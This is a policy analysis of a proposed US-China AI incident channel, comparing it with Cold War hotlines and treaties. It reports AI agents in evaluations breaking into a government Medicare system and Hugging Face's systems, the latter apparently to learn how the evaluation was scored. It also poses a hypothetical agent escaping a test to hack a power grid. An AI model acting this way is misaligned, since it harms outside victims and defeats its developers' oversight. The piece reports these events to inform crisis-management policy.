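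Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Without defined limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He would first work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start or widen a war, which he says nobody has yet done properly.

### Accidents that look like attacks

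The incident channel deals with a different danger, incidents that no one intended as an attack. OpenAI says that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

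The July attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed Amodei, also came from a test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking evaluation, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

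Neither victim had much reason to suspect an act of war by the United States, but a Chinese victim would have more. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, who asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. He thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction.

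### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an American company tests an agent's hacking skills on a copy of an electricity network. A mistake in the setup lets the agent reach the internet, and it breaks into the control computers of a real power company in southern China. The power company's engineers notice two days later.

Investigators can prove that someone got in and list most of the machines the intruder touched. They can see that the commands came from rented servers, perhaps in a third country, and faster than a person could type. But state hackers rent similar servers and use AI agents too. Officials in Beijing also have good reason to know that a "test" can be a cover story, since Chinese state hackers used that story on Anthropic's agent in 2025.

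#### Who calls

The company might discover the mistake first, but no American office is responsible for knowing about every test a laboratory runs. California requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Someone in Washington would then have to decide to tell Beijing that American software had been inside a Chinese power grid. If Beijing noticed first, calling Washington would reveal some of what its monitoring can detect. Officials on both sides would be tempted to wait until they knew more.

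Washington's explanation that an intrusion was an accident is more credible if it comes before the victim notices. As an invented example, suppose Chinese officials think one in ten intrusions of this kind is accidental. If Washington would claim an accident after being caught in 80% of accidental intrusions and 20% of deliberate ones, its claim would raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 10% to only 31%. If it would call before the victim noticed anything in half of accidental intrusions but only 2% of deliberate ones, a call would raise their estimate to about 74%.

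An early warning is much more convincing evidence of an accident because an attacker would rarely reveal its own attack. In the Hugging Face case, a warning would have come too late to have this effect, since the victim had gone public four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. A channel could make matters worse if officials did not use it. On the first set of numbers, silence would lower China's estimate of the chance of an accident from 10% to under 3%, because China would expect an innocent government to have called.

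#### What the company could prove

The best evidence would be the company's records of the instructions it gave the agent, the agent's written reasoning and the commands the agent sent. But a company that hides this reasoning from its customers would be unlikely to want to send it to Beijing. Chinese investigators would also wonder whether the company had altered the records.

The company could help with the second problem by giving a neutral party a hash of its records before each test and at intervals during it. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but does not reveal the file's contents. The company could later show the relevant pages and prove that it had not written them after the event. It could not prove that its records were complete, or that no intelligence officer had suggested the test.

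Stopping the agent would help the power company but would reveal little about whether the attack was intentional, since a government that had ordered the attack could also stop it. Chinese engineers would still not know whether the agent had left a hidden way back in, or whether American agencies had kept a copy of what it found.

The problem is harder with open-weight models. If someone in Europe used Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, Moonshot would have no record of it. Officials in Beijing could honestly say they knew nothing, and the channel would not help if neither government had any information to share.

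### The Cold War precedents

Berkowitz notes that some commentators compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which always carried written messages rather than calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The next year, the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teletype, a machine that prints typed messages, so that nobody would have to interpret speech in a hurry. Staff kept the line ready around the clock and tested it constantly.

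The hotline's first serious use, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, resembles the case that worries LaRoche. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, before the Soviet Union could misread the flights.

Two later agreements went further than the hotline. The table compares them with what the two governments have published about AI.

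| Agreement | When it applies | Who handles it | What each side has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | "In time of emergency" | Staffed terminals in both capitals | Deliver messages promptly to the head of government |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon | Both governments, using the hotline if urgent | Notify the other side immediately |
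| Incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | Warships and military aircraft operating near each other | The two navies, with yearly reviews | Keep clear, avoid simulated attacks, give notice of dangerous actions |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Send prompt warnings, according to Bessent |

The 1971 agreement is a better model for the AI channel than the hotline, because it specified the kind of event that each side had to report. The hotline worked without a definition of an emergency, which weakens one common criticism of the AI channel, but its users were national leaders who knew when they were in a crisis. An AI incident begins on a company's servers, and someone has to recognise it and report it to the government.

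The incidents at sea agreement set rules for how captains behaved near the other navy without limiting the number or power of either side's ships, so both countries could sign it and compete as hard as before. An equivalent for AI might forbid hacking tests on computers connected to the internet, or require test agents to carry a mark that an investigator could recognise. Violations would be harder to detect than at sea, where each navy could see the other breaking the rules, because a laboratory's test is invisible until it goes wrong.

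China's record with crisis lines is also a reason for caution. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing suspended several military talks in August 2022 over US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to the island.

### What the leaders mean by strategic stability

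The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said in May that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Chinese officials have since spoken of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In Chinese diplomacy, "respect" usually means that Washington should not interfere in what Beijing calls its core interests, above all Taiwan.

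Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that Washington's account of the May summit presented a set of business deals, while Beijing's presented a doctrine. She calls the phrase "strategic stability" "a mutually useful ambiguity". CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), thinks Xi wanted to prolong the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to restrain Taiwan.

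In the nuclear strategists' sense of the term, a chip rule matters only if it gives one side a new reason to strike first or build more weapons, perhaps by making China fear that it will fall permanently behind. The leaders' phrase covers far more. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry invoked it in a statement, relayed by United Daily News, condemning American chip and remote-access rules, investment limits, and Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI startups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University also applies it to Taiwan.

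The incident channel, like any crisis line, would be most useful when relations are at their worst. The Soviet and American governments kept their line open through decades of hostility. But China's Foreign Ministry calls the AI dialogue "an inherent element" of the wider relationship. If Beijing decides that Washington has damaged that relationship, it may suspend the AI talks along with everything else, when the two governments most need to reach each other.

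### What to expect before and after Miami

Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told the news agency AFP that the real questions about the channel are whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public answer to either question and no account of what a government should do after an alert. These gaps may be harmless, since governments often settle operating details in private.

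Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted rented chips under a rule that Bessent's Treasury helped write. Bessent therefore leads the talks on shared risks while his department helps the United States compete with China. After Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits would not change Washington's choice to compete.

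The advantages of running the AI dialogue through the trade talks are that Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their leaders, which the experts in Geneva lacked. The drawback is that AI safety becomes another item to trade against tariffs and magnets, and safety engineers may again be absent from the talks.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve such talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wants to exchange methods of testing models before release. Abiri, who argued against sacrificing safety rules for a lead, proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the governments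 next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Testing methods would be a sensible place to begin, because a company can explain how it checks a model for dangerous behaviour without showing how it built the model, although sharing hacking tests could teach the other side new attacks.

The two governments also share a worry about models that can hack. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can do this and were trained on sensitive data, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). A Chinese spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain" on the same day in December that A News reported the proposal.

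Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Neither government seems to have announced what they will discuss on AI, and Washington has asked the G20 not to regulate the technology. The trade truce expires less than four weeks later, so chips and minerals will probably take up most of the meeting. But the two leaders could still settle the most useful missing details of the incident channel without a treaty. They could name an office in each capital that answers at all hours, and agree that any test agent that enters the other country's systems counts as an incident.
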